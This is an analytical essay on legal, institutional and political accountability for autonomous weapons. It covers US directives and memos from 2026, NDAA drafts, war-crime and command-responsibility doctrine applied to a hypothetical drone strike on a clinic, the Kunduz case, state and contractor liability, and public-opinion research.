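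Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons and does not require it to publish the result. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but only a minority have disclosed a regular review procedure.

The United Kingdom is one of them and has published an outline of its weapons reviews. Its 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Either real-time supervision or limits set on the weapon in advance can satisfy that condition, so Britain could probably accept the launcher-hunting drone if its limits were tight enough. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons much more narrowly, as lethal, free of human involvement throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions,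 adding a working off switch would take it out of the category.

### A new directive, and the plans around it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have a newer version that it has not released, since it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

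The order came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents slowed the adoption of AI and tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to deploying it. The memorandum still requires AI to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. It also calls for the new directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which a weapon would fail to do if it attacked something its commander never intended.

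However, the memorandum's accountability clause is mainly about Americans' rights at home. It prohibits the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting these obligations and for protecting privacy and civil liberties. The clause does not mention unintended attacks. Commanders remain responsible for those under other rules, but the president did not require the new directive to strengthen that responsibility.

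The new targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to attack, makes the missing directive more important. Its chapter on the future warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. This is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI and says the moral and legal dilemmas call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not provide.

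More AI could also improve human control over targeting, as long as commanders still make the decisions themselves. NDTV reports that some experts hope software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check, which would give the commander more information before deciding.

A week after the memorandum, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) sent the Pentagon a letter warning against a hasty revision. Gallego argued that if an accident harmed allies or civilians, a host country could restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm. His argument should appeal even to a force that cares only about its own losses, because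 it could lose access to a base. The argument is weaker where US forces do not need a host country's permission.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Pentagon is short of specialists to apply the new directive. In 2023 it authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people, but only three of the posts were filled as of February 2026, and government auditors thought the rest would probably stay empty, according to KJZZ. The division helps teach project teams about the department's guidelines for responsible AI, which the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction. Four of the ten project officials in the auditors' survey said that their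 requirements were not aligned with those guidelines.

### When officials have to answer for delay

On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed a memo meant to stop officials from holding back useful counter-drone systems, which detect drones and shoot down, jam or otherwise disable them. Most reviews are instead meant to stop a force from approving a dangerous weapon.

Under the memo, every step in the approval process must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes, according to ExecutiveGov. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an office does not reply within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's staff. Lawyers should complete weapons reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for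 the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are also to give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, under which officials are to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

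The memo does not change the rules for using these systems in operations, and many of the systems, such as hand-held jammers, are not autonomous. But Directive 3000.09 would usually exempt supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base against drones from senior review, so the legal and safety reviews that the memo speeds up are among the main checks on those weapons before use.

Hegseth has a reasonable case for speed. He calls small drones "the defining threat of our time", and Vincent describes a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Reviewers seldom get blamed for such deaths, even if a better defence was awaiting their review, because the enemy fired the weapon. They would find it much harder to explain an accident with a system they had approved.

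A rough calculation shows when it would be better not to wait. Suppose a base expects one drone attack a year, each attack kills three people, and a new system would stop half of them. Delaying the system by six months for further review would then lead to 0.75 more deaths on average. Suppose the review would find and fix any fault that would otherwise bring down a friendly helicopter and kill all ten people on board. The delay would save lives on balance only if the chance of such a fault were above 7.5%.

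An official who is blamed for accidents but never for delay may hold back a system even if the chance of a fault is only 1%. The memo corrects this, but it could push officials too far the other way. If they are always questioned about delays, while accidents are put down to bad luck, the same official may approve a system with a 15% chance of a fatal fault. Officials need to expect consequences for both needless delay and unsafe approval. The memo requires a signed explanation for a refusal. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar requirement for approvals, although ordinary safety paperwork presumably shows who gave them. A signed page with each interim approval, stating the known risks and when the approval expires, would take little time to write.

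Ten days is probably plenty of time for a lawyer to review a familiar jammer, but it leaves much less margin for reviewing an interceptor that relies on software to distinguish drones from light aircraft. The ten days start only when the lawyer has the required information, so a careful lawyer could still insist on proper test results, but the wait for them might then be recorded as a delay. The rule against repeating safety reviews also saves time, but one service's mistake can then spread to the others.

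Another part of the memo could improve control by treating delivery of a system as a success only when operators can use it lawfully and safely, which includes having the right training. The Army sent Patriot to war in 2003 without meeting that standard.

### What Congress might put into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it without Congress. The bill would also add more specific requirements. Liang reports that autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene in or stop an attack, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

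The records would help investigators show that harm resulted from a failure of control. In the Kargu-2 case in Libya, anyone with access to such a record could have determined who or what picked the targets. Near misses are useful because they are more common than fatal accidents and may reveal the same faults. But information may not be enough, since the Army did not act in time on the results of its own pre-war tests of Patriot.

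The Senate committee's draft would still allow autonomous weapons in the armed forces. It tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the outright ban Liang describes covers only decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. A weapon would have to *allow* supervision, but a commander might still be able to use it without a supervisor. It is also unclear how a drone without a radio link would meet the requirement for intervention, and whether an automatic abort would count.

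The House text requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the details to the department. It does include a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, so some form of incident reporting has support in both chambers. Leaving the details to the Pentagon lets it adapt faster than Congress when technology changes, but also lets it decide how strictly to check itself.

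The administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy. The military services run most tests themselves, so the cut might not reduce the number of test flights. But it would leave fewer people from outside the service that is buying the weapon to judge whether those flights resembled combat.

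The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could make that independence more important. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command on 30 September and that the target for it to begin operating is 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers. The Senate committee's version of the command would also have authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Putting operators and testers under one commander may help them find faults sooner, and it would give Congress one person to question when something goes wrong. But that commander would also be judging the safety of weapons he or she is supposed to field quickly.

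Congress may have limited power to stop the command. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise it by law, but the National Law Review says that the president can create it himself and may need Congress only for special budget and purchasing powers. The Senate would still have to confirm the four-star commander. The internal memo says that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has.

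The bill's final wording was still under negotiation in early December 2026, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House had passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, largely along party lines, but the Senate had failed that month to get enough votes to begin debating its own version. If negotiators drop any provisions on autonomous weapons, Congress may reconsider them in 2027. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers then and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

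## Legal liability after an autonomous system does harm

If a weapon passes its reviews and then kills the wrong people, prosecutors can charge individuals, the armed force can discipline its own members, the state may owe reparations, and victims can try to sue. Each of these routes requires different proof.

Suppose the US Army fields the launcher-hunting drone that had to go through the Pentagon's reviews. A colonel approves a search area on the edge of a foreign town and decides that one operator can supervise six drones. A sergeant launches them. While the sergeant is watching another screen, one drone's software misidentifies a lorry full of oxygen cylinders outside a clinic as a rocket launcher. The drone dives at the lorry, and 12 people die.

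### What the sergeant knew

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a hospital. The United States has not joined the court, but lawyers widely refer to the statute. Under the statute, a prosecutor generally has to prove both intent and knowledge. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller adds that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, so carelessness alone is not enough.

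The sergeant is therefore probably not a war criminal. He meant to destroy rocket launchers and did not know that the drone would hit a clinic. An honest mistake is a defence even when it is grossly negligent. Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank.

Autonomy mainly changes the evidence a prosecutor needs. A court can ask what a gunner saw when he fired at a building, but the sergeant never looked at the lorry, so a prosecutor would have to show what the sergeant knew about the software. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that this is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably because it has learned something new, misread a sensor or malfunctioned. But Heller expects deliberate crimes to leave traces, since someone who ordered or programmed an attack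 on a clinic would probably appear in the system's records. An operator who kept using a drone after it had attacked civilian lorries could also hardly claim that another such attack surprised him.

Critics worry that programmers, testers, commanders and manufacturers will all blame each other. Heller replies that when more people are involved, it is more likely that at least one of them knew about the danger. For example, a programmer might have noticed that the software confused gas cylinders with launch tubes. Heller thinks that programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime even if the officer who used the weapon was innocent. That seems optimistic for the ICC, because its statute requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who kept quiet to meet a deadline had no such purpose.

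### What the colonel should have known

*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute now sets out what a prosecutor must prove against a military commander.

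| Element | The clinic case |
|---|---|
| The commander's forces committed a crime that the court can try | Very hard to prove, because the drone cannot form a criminal intent and the sergeant made a mistake |
| The commander had effective command or authority over those forces | Easy to prove for the sergeant, but harder for a programmer who works for a contractor |
| The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known | Depends on which test results, warnings and earlier incidents the colonel could have seen |
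| The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime, or to report it to the authorities | Depends on whether the colonel could have recalled the drone, narrowed its search area or assigned more operators |
| The crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control | Requires evidence that better supervision would have prevented the strike |

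Human Rights Watch (2015) argued in *Mind the Gap* that commanders would usually escape liability for what fully autonomous weapons do. Its main reason is that a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires, so the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. Even if a robot could commit a crime, the commander might not understand the software well enough to foresee an attack, or might be unable to stop it after losing the radio link.

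Heller accepts the first point when none of the people involved had a criminal state of mind. But if the sergeant had deliberately sent the drone to destroy the clinic, the ordinary rules would apply to the colonel. Prosecutors would not need to name the culprit. In the *Orić* case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control.

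The legal scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed a way around the first element. He compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy, whose head can be guilty of what the organisation does even if the subordinates lacked criminal intent. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubts that this works, because the people who run a complex weapon may not have the kind of control an official has over a bureaucracy. Ohlin accepts that a prosecutor would still have to prove at least recklessness. Giving one sergeant six drones might qualify, but only if the colonel was aware of how dangerous that was.

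### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a moral version of the argument in 2007. He considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime:

- The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, and cannot predict everything that a learning machine will do.
- The commander did not choose the target, so it would be unfair to blame him or her for the weapon's choice.
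- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon causes a wrongful death. He also thought that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for such deaths, so he argued that armies should not use these weapons.

The argument depends on the weapon being autonomous in a demanding sense. Schieman points out in *The Soldier's Share* that Sparrow had in mind machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. The drone that hit the clinic has neither, and people had given it a type of target to search for. Heller argues that in such cases the humans who set the targeting rules have decided to kill.

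Schieman also argues that people can share the blame for what an autonomous system does, just as commanders already share responsibility for what their soldiers choose to do. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had previously told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. Green was to blame for the murders, but so were superiors who had strong evidence that he could not be trusted with a weapon and kept him on duty. By the same logic, officers who send a drone to a town share the blame for the harm it does there if they had reason to believe that it could not tell a launcher from a lorry.

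Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, calls soldiers autonomous weapon systems because no amount of training makes their judgment fully predictable. Armies use them anyway because training and supervision provide enough confidence that they will obey the law. Corn would let a force field an autonomous weapon only after validating that it deserves similar confidence. Where the weapon is used matters as much as the weapon itself. Neither an anti-personnel landmine nor the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a warship, can tell civilians from soldiers, but Phalanx fires at fast, low-flying objects at sea, where civilians are very unlikely to be the target. On this view, if an autonomous drone hits a clinic at the edge of a town, the people to question are those who approved the drone and the colonel who chose to use it there.

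These replies work better against Sparrow than against Human Rights Watch. Green's superiors may have been morally to blame, but that does not make them guilty of his crimes. Heller answers Human Rights Watch more directly by arguing that the same gap exists today. A cruise missile can malfunction and a soldier can misread a situation, and no one goes to prison for an honest mistake in either case. Accountability is an argument against autonomous weapons only if they cause more of these unpunishable errors than soldiers do. It is too early to say whether they will, because public data on their performance in combat are scarce.

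Heller's comparison covers only criminal law. A gunner who carelessly shells an ambulance may not be a war criminal, but he can still lose his post. If software makes the same error, there may be no careless gunner to discipline, and discipline is often the only penalty for a mistaken attack.

### Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, belonging to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 42 people and lasted more than 30 minutes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*. The aircraft was crewed, and people chose the target. They were looking for a Taliban-controlled site about 400 metres away, as WTVR's *16 punished for fatal bombing error* (2016) reports.

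General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, appointed another general to investigate. According to Dickinson's summary of the errors the investigators found, the crew took off early, without the no-strike list. A video link failed, so senior commanders could not see what the crew saw. Insurgents fired on the aircraft, which disrupted the alignment of its targeting system. Troops on the ground confirmed the target without being able to see it. Officials at headquarters had the hospital's coordinates and the no-strike list, but did not realise that they matched. The attack did not stop immediately when MSF staff contacted the US military.

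The US military disciplined 16 people, including a two-star general, for the attack on the hospital. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016), one officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. Nobody faced a court martial, and the Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry, RFE/RL reported. The US government paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person wounded.

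General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, said that the lack of intent "takes it out of the realm of a war crime", according to The Washington Times (2016). Even if he was right, the lack of intent does not fully explain why nobody was prosecuted. Someone may still have been reckless, and American military law also makes neglect of duty an offence without proof of intent. The investigators had concluded that some personnel violated the law of war. The military could have considered courts martial for neglect of duty, but chose administrative penalties. Gossman, in *Afghan Inquiry Slaps Wrists, Sidelines Justice*, objected that the military had investigated itself. Campbell commanded the forces in question, appointed the investigator and largely approved the report.

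An inquiry into the clinic strike would have fewer visible mistakes to examine. At Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew why they thought the hospital was the target. In the clinic case, the drone's software made the equivalent decision, possibly because of choices engineers made years earlier about training images. The inquiry could still criticise the colonel for the search area and the staffing.

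Dickinson thinks that administrative penalties deserve more attention for autonomous weapons because they do not require criminal intent and can come with wider reforms. After Kunduz, the military imposed 16 mild penalties, and the defense secretary ordered reviews of the rules of engagement, training and command systems. But administrative penalties depend on the military's willingness to impose them. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake but punished nobody (Chomanski 2023, *A Moral Bind?*).

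### When the state has to pay

A state is responsible under international law if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The clinic case easily meets the first condition because an army is an organ of the state. The United States would be responsible for the strike even if the sergeant had disobeyed orders, and nobody would have to show which individual was at fault.

The second condition is harder to meet because a mistaken attack is not automatically unlawful. Attackers must take feasible precautions to verify that the target is military, so a claimant might argue that the Army skipped a test or could easily have assigned more operators. Most of the evidence would be software, logs and test results held by the state that would have to pay, whereas with a crewed aircraft much of it would concern what the crew saw and heard.

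If an army takes every feasible precaution and its software still fails, the victims might be owed nothing. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) warns that autonomous weapons may sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She would make states pay for such "war torts" rather than convict people who lacked criminal intent. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, when machines injured many people by accident and courts developed modern tort law in response.

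Dickinson objects that states are already responsible for violations of the law of war, so it is unclear what the new label adds. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same main title, addresses a wider gap, that no one has to compensate civilians for lawful but unintended harm. Covering that harm would clearly add something, and it would also spare the clinic's victims from having to prove what was wrong with the software. Dickinson's other objection, that there are few international courts where anyone could bring such a claim, is harder to answer. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, its jurisdiction is limited, and governments are often reluctant to use it.

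Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over a similar accident. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the highly automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The United States settled in 1996 without admitting liability, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims. That was about $250,000 per victim, roughly 40 times what families received for each person killed at Kunduz.

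The amount a government must pay in compensation for each death could affect how much supervision it is willing to fund. Suppose an autonomous drone wrongly attacks civilians on one flight in 1,000 and kills ten people each time, and that closer supervision would halve the rate of these attacks at a cost of $1,000 per flight. Supervision would then cost $200,000 for each life saved. A government that cared only about its own costs would pay for it if each death cost $250,000 in compensation, but not if each death cost $6,000. Compensation may have less influence on a commander because it usually comes out of the national budget. He may not notice the bill unless the ministry passes it on to his unit or counts it against him.

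### Suing in American courts

The clinic's victims would have almost no chance of winning a suit against the US government in US courts. The government is immune unless Congress has agreed to let people sue it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many suits over negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims that arise from the military's combat activities in wartime (the *combatant-activities exception*) and claims that arise in a foreign country. The victims would lose on these grounds before anyone examined the software, whether a person or a program chose the target.

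They might therefore sue the company that made the drone. The combatant-activities exception does not mention contractors, but some courts have used it to protect them too. When relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued both the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis, a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), which concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly, which allowed him to obtain tools for building the bomb and walk around the base unescorted. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligence. Lower courts threw out the case because it arose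 from combat activities. The Supreme Court reversed their decision by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely was suing over.

A different rule, from the 1988 case *Boyle v. United Technologies*, covers defective equipment. A Marine pilot drowned in a crashed helicopter, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The court held that a supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of. A manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature that the contract allowed it to add. The court's example was a contract for an air conditioner that specifies only the cooling capacity.

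The drone could resemble either the helicopter or the air conditioner, depending on how closely the Army specified or approved its software. If the contract said only that the software must recognise 95% of rocket launchers, the company was free to make it better at recognising lorries. If the Army studied the software's errors and approved that exact version, the company has a stronger defence. Machine learning makes the distinction harder to apply, because no engineer writes down a precise rule for telling a launcher from a lorry. The Army may have approved the training data and the test scores without anyone specifying how the software should treat a lorry carrying oxygen cylinders.

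Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) explains that plaintiffs can now proceed by showing that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted. The clinic's victims could argue that the Army wanted to hit a launcher and the company supplied a drone that hit a lorry. The company would probably blame the colonel for using it near a town. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar concern in his dissent, writing that Fluor might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime decisions. This would burden the military, but it might also help a court find out why the sergeant had six drones to watch.

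The ruling only allowed Hencely to continue his suit. Foreign victims would also have to persuade an American court to hear a case about a war abroad, perhaps under foreign law, and the government could try to keep the evidence secret. Still, even a small chance of a large judgment gives a company a reason to test its software more carefully.

### When it is safer not to know

Some of these rules give commanders a legal reason to avoid learning about risks. A prosecutor who alleges recklessness has to show that the colonel knew of the risk. A system that monitors the drones closely would provide that evidence, so the colonel might be legally safer without one.

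Suppose that, without monitoring, 2% of operations end in a mistaken attack on civilians, and the colonel is punished after 5% of those attacks. His risk of punishment is 0.1% per operation. Monitoring halves the rate of mistaken attacks to 1% of operations. But it also records every warning the colonel received, so he is now punished after 20% of mistaken attacks, and his risk doubles to 0.2% per operation.

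These numbers are invented. It would be hard to prove that a commander turned down monitoring for legal reasons, because commanders would be unlikely to record that motive. Commanders also want information to protect their own forces, so the incentive to stay ignorant is probably strongest when the likely victims are foreign civilians.

The duty to know is supposed to remove a commander's incentive to stay ignorant. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for crimes that he should have known about, and ICC judges have read this as a duty to inquire. The Yugoslavia tribunal was more lenient and held a commander liable only if he already had some information that should have alerted him. Many legal systems also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as equivalent to knowing it. A colonel who tells his staff to stop sending him incident reports would therefore run a considerable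 risk of liability.

However, the duty in Article 28 concerns crimes by subordinates, so if the clinic strike was an accident, there was no crime for the colonel to know about. The rule on deliberate ignorance also helps less when nobody in the organisation has the information. If the Army never records near misses, the colonel has no reports to avoid. This can happen without anyone intending it, since some officials in the government auditors' survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

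Military discipline could close more of the gap, because a force can punish neglect without proving a war crime. The force could treat failing to monitor a drone as misconduct in itself. In the example, the colonel would be less likely to be punished if he monitored the drone, provided that his chance of punishment after an unmonitored mistake rose from 5% to above 10%.

A similar problem arises with the switch that stops a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* argues that commanders cannot be responsible for an errant system that they are unable to turn off. That seems fair to a commander who had no say in the design, but perverse if he chose a drone without an off switch. The article also proposes penalising people who wrongly override a system that was working properly. This could discourage operators from intervening, and to limit that risk the article would excuse any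 intervention that was justified at the time, whatever its result. It also recommends that states build in a way for people to intervene. Making that a legal duty would help, because anyone who left out the switch could then be liable for doing so and could no longer use its absence as a defence.

Suppliers have some of the same incentives. The *Boyle* court required them to warn the government because they might otherwise hide known risks to protect a contract. But a company cannot warn about a fault it never looked for. The government can reduce this problem by specifying the tests itself and paying for them.

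Another approach is to investigate incidents separately from assigning blame. Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations of AI incidents, modeled on civil aviation, where investigators try to prevent the next accident and other authorities deal with guilt. If the sergeant could report a near miss without creating evidence against himself, the Army would probably hear about more of them. Some careless people would escape punishment, which may be acceptable for near misses but is harder to justify after 12 deaths.

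### Accepting blame in advance

Some philosophers want to settle responsibility before anyone uses an autonomous weapon. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person could willingly accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) developed a similar idea, the "moral gambit", in which the people who design, develop or use a system accept moral responsibility even for effects they could not predict. Taddeo and Blanchard restrict this to non-lethal weapons.

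In principle, a colonel whose signature makes him responsible whatever he knew has no reason to stay ignorant, because learning more can only help him. But signing does not establish the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires, so the consequences would have to be disciplinary, financial or professional.

Chomanski raises two objections, which are in tension with each other. The first is that militaries would not enforce the promise. He cites the Kabul strike and a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American commanders had little reason to pursue cases that might cast doubt on their own judgment. If the Pentagon punished no one for ten deaths in a widely reported strike, it might not punish someone just because they had signed a form.

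The second objection is that enforcement might make officers too cautious, for the same reason that weapons reviewers may hold back a useful system. Chomanski compares these reviewers to American drug regulators. In the early 1980s, drug reviewers were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer might similarly leave a drone on the ground when using it would save lives.

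The evidence for the first objection is stronger, at least for the United States. Chomanski's main military example of excessive caution is UN peacekeepers, who answer to both the UN and their own governments and usually have much less at stake than an army at war. The Kunduz and Kabul strikes suggest that American officers have little to fear from an honest mistake. They would probably still be willing to use a drone that clearly saved lives if the military reliably imposed a moderate penalty.

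The sergeant could not change the software, the search area or the number of drones, so his signature would do little to make the next operation safer. The colonel should sign for the search area and the staffing, and the officials who approved the drone should sign for its known error rate.

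## Pressure from voters, suppliers and other states

Voters, suppliers and foreign governments can act on much less evidence than a court needs to punish someone for a drone strike on a clinic. Even before an autonomous weapon has harmed anyone, voters can turn against a government because the weapon frightens them, a software company can refuse to sell, and other states can push for new rules.

### What people object to

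Most people oppose autonomous weapons when pollsters ask about them without any context. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that the political scientist Charli Carpenter found about 55% of American adults opposed in 2013, and that later Ipsos polls in several countries put opposition at about 61%. Carpenter writes in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that most of the military personnel in her survey were also opposed.

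In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firm this opposition was. He asked some respondents about autonomous weapons without context and gave others a reason to want them, such as protecting American troops. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Carpenter objected that such questions create opinions instead of measuring them. Horowitz concedes in his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that he never described the weapons as clearly worse than the alternatives, because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed. Carpenter measured what people think before a public debate, while Horowitz measured how far a government might change their minds during one.

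Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a more detailed experiment with 999 American adults in June 2022. Respondents read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, in which a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can send either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose software does. The information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents varied between groups. Each respondent then chose a drone.

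| Information about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The 7% comes directly from the study, and the other shares are estimates based on its odds ratios. A modest advantage in accuracy turned overwhelming opposition into majority support. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so roughly a third of respondents still wanted a human pilot even if that pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

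Another version of the scenario had equal risks but added that officers would have to answer for any unlawful deaths. This made no significant difference to people's choices. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. The researchers caution that their description of accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone. Still, the results suggest that voters would push a government harder for accurate weapons than for accountability. Voters would have to rely heavily on the military's claims about accuracy, because it holds most of the test results.

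People in other countries seem to react similarly. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test of risk information in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*) and found similar effects in all four. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. The least popular in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Its average rating was below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it scored 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of military AI. Moral objections to lethal autonomy predicted opposition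 to the fully autonomous system, but barely predicted people's views of the six uses as a whole.

Public pressure is therefore likely to focus on weapons that kill without human approval. Respondents were more comfortable with software that suggests targets or attacks to a human. The questions did not specify how much time the human would have to check the suggestions, so a government might satisfy much of the public with only nominal control.

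### Blame and votes

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone's operator less the more autonomy the drone had. That may be fair to the operator, but the blame could shift to the government or the manufacturer, or it could disappear.

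Studies of civilian accidents give mixed evidence about how voters might react when an autonomous weapon causes harm. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reviews one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for an accident than a human driver. In another, people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally severe crash caused by a human, and put more blame on the designers. A government that chose such a weapon may suffer politically if voters react as in the second study, but removing the human also removes some of the political risk if they react as in the first.

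A government may lose few votes over autonomous weapons even if voters have strong opinions about them. In February 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for ITIF, a Washington think tank. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which was partly about such weapons, and only 12% had heard a lot.

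A rough calculation shows that human control can have wide support in surveys but change few votes. If only the 12% who follow the issue closely consider it when they vote, 79% of them want human control, and a tenth of those would change their vote over it, fewer than one voter in 100 would switch. That could decide a close election, but only if they all switched in the same direction. Support for a human decision was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans, so neither party gains much by promising it unless the other openly disagrees.

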